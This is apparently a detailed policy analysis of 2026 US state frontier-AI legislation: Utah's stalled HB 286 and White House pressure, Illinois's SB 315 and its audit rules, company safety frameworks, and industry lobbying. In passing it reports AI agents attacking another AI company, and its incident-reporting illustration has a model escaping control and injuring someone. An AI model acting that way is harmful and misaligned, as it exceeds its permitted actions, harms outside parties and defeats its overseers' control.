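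### The administration's case

The memo contains no legal argument, and the White House did not answer Axios's questions about it. The administration generally argues that differing state rules would burden AI companies and weaken the United States in its competition with China. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had often warned of a "patchwork" of state regulation.

That warning applies less well to HB 286 than to most state AI bills. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in Model Republic, an advocacy newsletter, points out that the bill copied much of California's SB 53 and let Utah accept federal incident reports in place of its own. Sacks had praised Governor Hochul for bringing New York's law closer to California's, and Fiefia did roughly the same from the start. But HB 286 had a wider list of reportable incidents than SB 53, higher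 penalties and a second set of duties for chatbots, so complying with it would still have taken some extra work.

The word "unfixable" would make more sense if the administration objected to any state regulating frontier developers, since no amendment could then have satisfied it. This would also explain why officials reportedly proposed none. Axios noted that Utah's bill, together with California's law, could help set a national standard in practice just as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption.

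The national security argument is difficult to assess because nobody explained it in public. Advanced models have military uses, and the risks that HB 286 covered include weapons and cyberattacks, which are largely federal concerns. But the bill put its duties on companies, although Schultz's remark implied that they fell on the federal government. KUER reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has generally supported Trump, told NPR that Sacks was inconsistent. Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on exporting Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

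### The conservative case for the bill

Some conservatives argued that HB 286 fit their principles. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that the bill created no new agency and left technical decisions to companies. He added that states have long protected consumers and children, and that the Tenth Amendment reserves to them the powers not given to the federal government. He argued that if the bill had flaws, the White House should have proposed fixes.

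Haskins also wrote that the bill gave trial lawyers no private right to sue. People harmed by a model could not have sued under the bill, but whistleblowers could have sued their employers. His most distinctive argument was that American companies would otherwise follow European or Chinese rules, because multinationals tend to adopt the strictest standard they face. That is a reason to have American rules, but it supports a single federal law at least as well as a Utah law.

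### The exception for child safety

Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, and Sacks had said of child safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that." Half of HB 286 concerned child safety. An opinion article in the Deseret News accused the White House of reneging on a compromise with Republican states.

The order's wording gives the White House a defence. According to Model Republic, the exception concerns what Sacks will ask Congress to leave alone when it writes a federal law. The order did not promise that officials would stay silent about state bills, and a memo opposing a bill does not preempt it. HB 286 also went well beyond child safety, as McCay observed, so even a generous reading of the exception would have covered only part of the bill.

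Sacks's public assurance was broader than the order, and the memo is difficult to reconcile with it. The White House called the whole bill unfixable, rejecting the child protection plans along with the rules on catastrophic risk, when it could have objected only to the latter. Adding the child protection plans had helped advocates build a coalition, but it did not protect the bill from federal opposition.

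### What Utah voters told pollsters

When Fiefia introduced HB 286, he claimed in a press release carried by Utah Policy that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported it. Public Opinion Strategies conducted the poll, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026). KSL reported that Secure AI Project and Encode AI commissioned a January poll, which was probably this one. The 90 per cent figure was for requiring AI developers to adopt safety protocols that would "manage critical risks and protect children", and 76 per cent supported this strongly. Seventy-one per cent worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much. The press release gave no sample size.

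The question's wording favours a high result. It combines two popular aims and mentions no drawbacks, so a respondent who cared only about children would probably have said yes. It also describes a general requirement and leaves out the bill's penalties and whistleblower rules. The result shows that the idea appealed to voters, but not that nine in ten had considered HB 286 and approved of it.

In December 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, which favours regulation, surveyed 6,200 voters nationally, including more than 500 in Utah. Among the Utah voters, 63 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. With a sample of that size, the figure for each party could easily be off by more than five points, but both majorities are large enough to withstand such an error. The survey took place before the memo, so the results don't show whether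 Republicans would still support that right once the president's staff opposed a particular bill.

A third poll, by the Sutherland Institute (2026), a conservative think tank in Utah, found that voters broadly supported AI regulation but gave parents, technology companies and schools more responsibility than government for keeping children safe. Many voters may therefore want rules without thinking the state should take the lead. None of the polls measured how strongly people would hold a missed vote against their legislator.

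### The primary and the plan for 2027

Fiefia became more critical of the administration after the bill stalled. In February he told KUER he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". By April he was running for the state Senate and telling Republican activists that the administration wanted "zero regulations on AI" and was wrong. His primary opponent was McCay, the incumbent, who had criticized the bill.

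Fiefia won the primary on 23 June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast, and is now senator-elect. He had made AI a centrepiece of his campaign, so the result shows that a Utah Republican could defy the White House on the subject and still win easily. AI may not have decided the race, however, since activists at one campaign meeting also discussed water supplies and immigration, according to Riccardi.

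By September some of the bill's ideas had support inside the state government. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI* reports that Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told a legislative committee that Utah did not need a plan for human extinction. But he suggested that lawmakers could consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. He spoke after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said nobody knew whether companies had disclosed every such incident. Cox had asked Congress for similar measures that week.

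At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said he planned to bring his bill back in the session that begins in January 2027. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The new bill could therefore be stricter than HB 286, which had no audit requirement, although KSL had predicted a narrower bill after HB 286 failed.

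### Federal pressure on Republican states

The Utah bill's failure shows that the White House can obstruct a state bill without a court ruling or an act of Congress. A private call or a one-line memo can discourage legislators in the president's party before they vote, whereas a governor's veto comes at the end of the process and legislators can override it. Riccardi reports that AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri also stalled because of the administration's resistance.

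The failure of Utah's HB 286 is weak evidence that such bills would pass if the White House stayed out. Nebraska's LB 1083 was similar and lost its frontier provisions without any reported White House involvement. Republican legislators may be reluctant to regulate frontier developers regardless, in which case federal opposition speeds up failures that would have happened without it.

Utah Republicans did not always defer to Washington. In June 2025 leading House Republicans opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Utah lawmakers challenge AI moratorium in Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025). Defending the state's right to legislate was easy for them because it did not commit them to any particular law. Passing HB 286 would have meant defying a specific request from a president of their own party.

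Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that in early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump in a letter that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to influence legislators in Utah. The letter came too late to help HB 286. Fiefia's next bill will be a better test of the White House's influence, particularly if officials object again and his colleagues have to decide whether to hold a vote.

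## How Illinois passed the third state law

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the frontier AI provisions of Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law keeps most of the provisions of California's law and adds a yearly independent audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, although OpenAI had backed a very different Illinois bill weeks earlier.

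### The competing bills

Illinois legislators had several designs to choose from in 2026:

| Bill | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Near copies of California's SB 53 | Did not become law |
| SB 3261 and HB 4705 | California template, child protection and an audit | HB 4705 went back to the Rules Committee on 27 March; the frontier half of SB 3261 reappeared in SB 315 |
| SB 3444 | A published safety plan in return for protection from liability | Did not become law |
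| SB 315 | California template and a yearly audit | Signed on 6 July |

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, traced SB 315 to SB 3261 in a report that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes at length. SB 315 kept the earlier bill's audit requirement but dropped its child protection half. Nebraska's committee had made the opposite choice, keeping chatbot rules and dropping frontier AI rules.

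### OpenAI and the liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

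If a carelessly tested model helped a group make a pathogen that killed 200 people, the victims' families would normally try to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, that would not have been enough to hold the developer liable. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that companies doing highly dangerous work do not usually get such a lenient standard. The bill also had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

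OpenAI testified in favour of this bill, and a spokesperson told Wired in April that the company supported the bill's approach. Anthropic opposed it, calling the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261 instead.

OpenAI changed its position in mid-May, when the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the shield was the bill's central provision and OpenAI could have objected to it in April, but the testimony did put its opposition on the record. Miller also quotes Transformer's report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which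 by then required audits.

OpenAI's reasons are uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time", so the company may have wanted to repair its reputation. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggests that it had seen where political opinion was heading. Both explanations fit the timing, as does a third, that OpenAI thought SB 315 was likely to pass and that supporting it would give the company more say over the details.

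### From a loan bill to a frontier law

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A Senate committee approved that version 11 to 0 in March 2025, and the bill then went unused for a year. Because the committee was voting on a lending bill, its vote is not evidence of support for AI regulation.

Reviving an old bill saved time because it had already completed its early stages. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate brought SB 315 back on 7 May 2026. Four days later Edly-Allen filed the first amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the entire text with the new Act. The Executive Committee recommended the amendment by 13 votes to 0 on 13 May.

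At that hearing, Senate Republican leader John Curran questioned how clearly the bill regulated auditors. Schweikert quotes him as saying he saw nothing to prevent "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job. Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* on 19 May, again replacing the whole text, and two more over the next two days. The later amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how developers could protect confidential information. The Daily Herald reports that they addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The Senate adopted all four amendments on 21 May and passed the bill the same day.

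The House moved just as quickly. On 25 May it voted 66 to 29 to suspend Rule 21, which covers notice of committee hearings, and its Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 the next day. The 29 members who voted no probably objected to the procedure rather than the bill, since nobody voted against SB 315 on the floor on 27 May. The House made no changes, so the Senate did not need to vote again. Representative Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored the bill in the House, filed a motion to reconsider the vote but withdrew it on 29 May, the date of final passage in the record.

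Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), but on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) puts the signing on a Monday, which fits only the earlier date.

### The yearly audit

Starting in 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them.

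The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the state does not license auditors or approve them in advance, and each developer chooses and pays its own.

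The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid the removal of documents and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also explain the auditor's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, name everyone who worked on the audit, and be signed by the lead auditor.

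The Act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. If Alder tested four models on time and the fifth a week late, an auditor might find substantial compliance and list the late test as a deviation. If Alder released the fifth model without testing it at all, that finding would be much harder to defend.

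An auditor would have little to check if Alder had promised only to "consider" such tests. Michigan's HB 4668 would require the auditor to identify any part of a framework too vague to test, but Illinois has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a company can satisfy the California template with an empty framework. The Illinois audit addresses only part of that complaint, because an outside auditor will check whether the company kept its promises but nobody has to judge whether the promises were adequate.

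Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers most of the law. The Act entitles these officials only to a redacted version, even on request, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes them as receiving full reports. Another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

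The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor also begin on the same day, so an audit early in 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Incident reports, penalties and local rules

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they learn enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. If Alder learned at noon on a Monday that a model had escaped its control and injured someone, it would have to tell the agency and the attorney general by noon on Thursday. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority by noon on Tuesday.

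The list of reportable incidents is still California's, so Illinois legislators made reports faster without widening what developers must report.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. It applies to a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, skips an audit, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited statement. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every year. The agency can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. Each company also pays a share of the cost of administering the law.

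The law bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, but not other AI. For example, it would not stop Chicago from adopting rules on an employer's use of a simple hiring algorithm. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bar more broadly than the text supports, as covering local AI regulation in general. The bar is still broader than California's, which displaces only recent local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

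Illinois also makes it harder to substitute federal rules for its own. The agency can accept compliance with a federal scheme only if that scheme requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. A federal law that matched only the 72-hour reporting deadline would not qualify. Congress could still preempt the state law, but a company could not avoid the audit by choosing to follow a weaker federal standard.

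Illinois lets whistleblowers on safety teams report through the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act so that employees outside the safety teams can report violations without retaliation. But the new protections do not include California's heavier burden of proof on employers.

The final text contains drafting errors. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 does not provide for any reports. Read literally, the exemption covers nothing, which could discourage employees from reporting. The clause on daily fines refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. The House voted sixteen days after the first draft, which left little time to notice such mistakes.

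### Which duties begin in 2027

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and any duty without a separate date starts then. Published summaries give different dates for when the duties begin.

| Duty | Start | Date in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Specific date |
| Independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, if later | Specific date |
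| Disclosure statement and fee | 1 January 2027 | Specific date |
| Transparency reports and summaries of internal risks | 1 January 2027 | None, so the general date applies |
| Ban on misleading statements | 1 January 2027 | None, so the general date applies |
| Incident reports | 1 January 2027 | None, so the general date applies |
| Whistleblower protections | 1 January 2027 | None, so the general date applies |

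Under the enacted text, only the framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028. National Law Review also gives 2028 for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, gives the same year for transparency reports. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date to 2028, without limiting this to the framework and the audit. A developer that relied on these summaries could miss a reporting deadline in the law's first year.

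In 2027, large developers must publish transparency reports that summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their safety frameworks, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Companies that already have a framework under California law can summarize their assessments under that. A company without one could argue that it has nothing to summarize that year, though it would still have to publish the basic facts about its model.

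### The dispute over auditors

TechNet opposed the audit to the end. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that the bill would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear guidance from regulators, according to Capitol News Illinois. Edly-Allen had already filed the amendment on auditors' qualifications, but it had not satisfied TechNet.

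Didech replied that suitable auditors already existed. He said House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had looked into this and found a growing number of small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work.

This reply addresses the supply of auditors but not TechNet's point about standards. Generally accepted auditing standards cover how auditors gather evidence and stay independent. They do not cover how good a test for dangerous biological knowledge must be, or how serious a lapse must be before a company is no longer in substantial compliance. The Act does not assign anyone to write such guidance. Representative Cusack's amendment in Massachusetts, by contrast, would have the attorney general set standards for evaluators.

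TechNet's objection is weaker than it first appears, because much of the audit concerns facts. An auditor does not need a national standard to establish whether Alder published its framework, ran the tests it promised and told the truth about the results. Judging whether managers have enough authority is harder, but financial auditors routinely assess internal controls. The risk is that two auditors could reach different conclusions about similar companies, and that developers would then hire the more lenient one. The ban on paying for a favourable result does not remove the pressure to be lenient, because there are only a handful of large frontier developers and a specialist audit firm might struggle to survive losing one as a client.

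Opponents also complained that Illinois was departing from a common plan. CNHI quotes one, named Kudon, as saying the bill violated the principle that three states would all follow "the same framework" in the first year of such laws. The objection is reasonable for a company that wants one set of rules, but the audit adds a cost without creating a conflict, because a company can use the same framework in all three states and hire an auditor for Illinois.

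Sources disagree about how far Illinois departed from New York on audits. WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large, while Latham & Watkins finds no counterpart to Illinois's audit requirement in New York or California law. The law firm's account better matches New York's amended text. WTOP may have been describing an earlier version, since Transformer reported that the original RAISE Act required audits until industry opposition led to their removal.

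### Why the bill passed

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, so SB 315 needed their support but could have passed without any Republican votes. Republican and industry support more plausibly explains why the bill passed so quickly and by such a large margin than why it passed at all.

Leaders of both parties supported the bill. The House extended its deadline for the bill, and Speaker Emanuel Welch became a chief co-sponsor, as did the Republican leader, Tony McCombie, on the day of the vote. In the Senate, the Republican Sue Rezin became a co-sponsor the day before the vote. Curran signed on six days after the vote, having won at least some of the clarifications he wanted. By the end of May, eight Republican senators and three Republican representatives had co-sponsored the bill. Most of the senators joined after both chambers had voted, when they risked little by supporting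 it, so the earlier support from Rezin and McCombie is better evidence of bipartisan agreement.

Cunningham, who sponsored the liability shield, became a co-sponsor of SB 315 on 27 May. Together with OpenAI's change of position, this left legislators with one main frontier bill, which the two best-known AI developers endorsed. TechNet could still object on behalf of the wider industry, but it could not easily claim that frontier developers found the rules unworkable. Both committees voted unanimously for the text that contained the audit.

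The sponsors also argued that the danger was already real. At the signing, Didech mentioned what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too capable at cyberattacks to release publicly. Mythos supports the bill better than the shooting does, because it is the kind of model a frontier law is meant to cover. A shooting would meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk only if more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured and the model had done one of the things the Act lists.

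Supporters also pointed to inaction in Washington. Edly-Allen said that Illinois would not wait for Congress, and Pritzker accused many federal politicians of being captive to special interests. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* links the bill's passage to the successful effort to block federal rules. This is plausibly how supporters saw it, but Congress had been just as inactive when HB 4705 stalled in March, so its inaction cannot by itself explain why SB 315 succeeded two months later.

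### How far other states resemble Illinois

Comparing bills within Illinois gives the best evidence of what allows a bill to pass, since they faced the same legislature in the same year. The liability shield and the combined frontier and child protection bills both failed, while a frontier bill with an audit requirement became law. An audit requirement was therefore not enough to keep a bill from passing, even when the industry's main trade group opposed it.

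Between HB 4705's return to the Rules Committee in late March and the votes in May, the sponsors dropped child protection, OpenAI changed its position, and Mythos became national news. Any of these could have helped the legislation pass, and the order of events doesn't show which mattered most. The outcome also doesn't prove that child protection hurt the bill's chances, because leaders may have preferred a new text on which both companies agreed.

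Illinois is even harder to compare with Utah. The two states had different governing parties, their leaders had different attitudes, and the final text of Illinois's bill, unlike Utah's, had public support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House also had far less influence over Illinois's Democratic majority than over Utah's Republicans. Illinois Republicans could support the bill without having to defend the decision to bring it forward, so the unanimous House vote does not show that a Republican legislature would pass the same bill.

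The companies' acceptance may carry over more easily to other states. OpenAI and Anthropic already had to prepare for California's and New York's rules when they endorsed SB 315, so the frameworks and reports it requires meant little new work. A fourth state that copied the Illinois text and accepted the same audit could add even less. But the companies endorsed the audit more than a year before they would have to pay for one, and before any auditor had published an unfavourable report. The industry may be less willing to support similar bills elsewhere after the first audit results in 2028 or 2029.

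## What companies did: signs of a national standard, and money in state politics

California, New York and Illinois have begun to influence how frontier developers behave across the United States, mostly through duties that a company cannot easily perform for one state alone. OpenAI, for example, publishes a single safety framework for the whole country, based on California's law and European rules. The influence is weaker for duties owed to a particular state's officials. It is also hard to separate from practices companies adopted voluntarily before any of these laws existed.

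### Why three states' laws could apply everywhere

Each of the three laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, wherever the company is based, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Texas company with users in Chicago must therefore follow Illinois's law. Following Illinois's rules everywhere is usually cheaper than blocking those users and losing their business, or paying to train and test a separate model for Illinois.

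Davis Wright Tremaine also expects a de facto national standard because developers deploy the same models nationwide. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* compares the likely result to the European Union's privacy law, which many global companies also follow outside Europe. These predictions fit some duties better than others.

Suppose Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, tests whether a model can help with biological weapons because California requires the company's framework to cover that risk. People in Ohio benefit from the same test, and they can also read the published framework. But Alder has to report safety incidents only to the authorities that the state laws name, so Ohio's officials might first hear of an incident from the news. Ohio's attorney general also could not sue Alder under California's law.

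One estimate puts the three states at about 40 per cent of the US AI market. They have a little over a fifth of the country's population and produce about a quarter of its economic output, so if the estimate measures customer spending, people and businesses there spend nearly twice the national average per person on AI. If it instead counts revenue by where developers have their headquarters, California alone could account for most of the market, but that share would be a poor measure of how many customers a company would lose by leaving. The estimate deserves little weight unless we know which definition it uses. The argument for a national standard doesn't depend on it, since few developers would give up California's customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

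### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, the day after the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to the vote date Perlo (2026) reported for NBC News. Crowell & Moring places both events on the same day and describes the framework as "expressly designed to align with the requirements of these three states". However, the framework names California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not New York's or Illinois's law.

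The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For all but manipulation, it sorts models into three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

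The European code addresses harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. European rules therefore widened the document that OpenAI also uses to comply with California's law. The company calls its work on manipulation exploratory and has set no tiers for it.

OpenAI makes one of its companies responsible for complying with California's law for covered models "in the United States", and it describes no separate procedures for other states. This is some evidence that OpenAI treats California's rules as national ones. But "in the United States" may only distinguish the American company from the Irish one that handles European compliance.

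The May text does not adopt the strictest state rules for the whole country. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. It promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines", which would let it report to New York within 72 hours and to California up to 15 days after discovery. Illinois's requirements had not taken effect, so OpenAI was not breaking any rule, but a company that followed the strictest standard everywhere would already have committed to an audit.

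OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which describes how it manages severe risks, including through practices the law doesn't require. The newer document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. The laws therefore seem to have changed what OpenAI publishes and which commitments it can be punished for breaking, but there is less evidence that they changed how it tests its models.

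### The other developers

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with California's SB 53, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). It released the plan on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The company had supported SB 53 and said the law would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

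Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had also published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This doesn't show whether the four companies adapt their policies for individual states.

Voluntary commitments offer another explanation for the policies. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the promise later. A developer might follow one policy across the country because it had promised to have one. Yet only twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, fewer than the twenty that had made the promise. The state laws require the developers they cover to publish a policy and penalize them for breaking its commitments.

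### Matching laws or stricter ones

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism". While Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI lobbies large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said he modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because people could not sue over violations. The frontier laws also give the public no right to sue, although whistleblowers can.

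OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the Illinois capital, and took part in private negotiations, Moore reported. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said OpenAI had worked to weaken both laws, but that its support for audits in Illinois had pleasantly surprised him.

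Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists the elements he wants states to share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warns that further additions would cause "policy creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to the federal government.

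The strategy is meant to lead to federal law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a national framework based on the consensus in state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, interprets this in a commentary of the same title as a plan to write the states' rules into federal law and then preempt the states. On that reading, each state that passes a matching law makes such a federal law more likely.

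Anthropic instead tries to raise the standard over time by backing laws that each go further than the last, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal site that summarizes Politico's reporting. In Massachusetts, it supported language that would require leading developers to engage independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

That bill has divided the companies that agreed on SB 315. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the AI provisions while OpenAI and Google oppose them. Opposing mandatory evaluations is consistent with reverse federalism, since no other state requires them. But the Massachusetts Senate's version requires no outside evaluation or audit and mostly follows California's law. If OpenAI opposes that version too, it is less willing to accept differences between state laws than its support for Illinois's audit suggested.

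The dispute also shows that the companies don't regard the national standard as settled. If three states had already set the rules for everyone, OpenAI and Google would have little reason to fight a fourth law.

### What another state law would add

A tenth law identical to California's would change little in the frameworks that companies already publish, but it would add another enforcer. MultiState notes that SB 315 gave a third attorney general a reason to watch frontier developers. If Alder broke its framework and California's attorney general chose not to sue, the attorney general of another state with the same law could.

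The extra fines would matter less. If ten states could each impose $1 million for the same first violation, Alder would face at most $10 million, or 0.05 per cent of its $20 billion revenue. Alder might worry more about a second investigation with access to its documents than about the fine.

The new state would also receive incident reports directly. This would help most in an emergency, when its hospitals or utilities might need to act quickly, but less if the state had nobody qualified to understand the reports.

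New duties could have a larger effect. Alder must publish a summary of its Illinois audit, which people in every state will be able to read, so a second state that required the same audit would gain little new information, while one that required an independent evaluation of the model would gain much more. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that later states should add substantive standards that go beyond disclosure. But CSIS finds that modest bills mirroring existing industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. The laws that would add the most may therefore be the hardest to pass, although Illinois's audit requirement shows that legislators can sometimes go further.

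More state laws could also affect Congress. Lehane argues that the size and influence of the states with similar laws should make it easier to adopt their approach nationally. But all three states so far are Democratic. Politico points out that OpenAI will struggle to shape the remaining state laws without Republicans, and Lehane suggested that Republican states might emphasize children's safety more. The bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee already did that, and none became a frontier law.

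A matching law would probably add little cost for a company the size of Alder. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build one compliance programme for all three states. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, another law firm's client alert, describes the laws as "overlapping but distinct" and recommends comparing them in detail, but it also recommends a single compliance framework. Each additional state would still have its own contacts, forms and possibly fees, and any difference in deadlines would complicate the response to an incident.

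How California applies its law may matter more than whether one more state copies it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early decisions, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If California accepted vague frameworks, companies could publish the same ones in every state that copied its law.

### Would the rules reach smaller companies?

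Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, objects that rules written for the largest developers also affect smaller firms. Lehane warns that differing state laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies.

The thresholds address much of this objection. To spare start-ups, Anthropic recommended limiting requirements to established frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers only about five to eight companies. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model, and doesn't train a frontier model itself, has no duties under any of the three laws.

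The thresholds don't exclude every small company, however. Birch, the invented developer with $80 million in revenue, would still have the lighter duties in California, as it would under the Massachusetts bill. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model could arguably have them too, because California counts the computing operations used in the original training run as well as in later changes. The number of models above the threshold is also likely to grow, and Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would still exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, but the lighter ones could apply to many more of them.

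Contracts could also pass some of the burden on to suppliers that no state law covers. Shumaker advises businesses to ask their AI suppliers to certify compliance, share audit summaries and report incidents within fixed periods. A cautious customer might demand the same of a small supplier, though customers could avoid burdening such suppliers by asking only for what the law requires.

### Election spending

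Politico reported in May 2026 that political committees funded by the AI industry were putting millions of dollars into state races across the country. In California, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten legislative races. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The clearest case of spending against a frontier law's sponsor comes from a federal race. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million trying to stop Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, from winning a seat in Congress. Legislators in other states could see that sponsoring such a bill might bring well-funded opposition if they later sought higher office.

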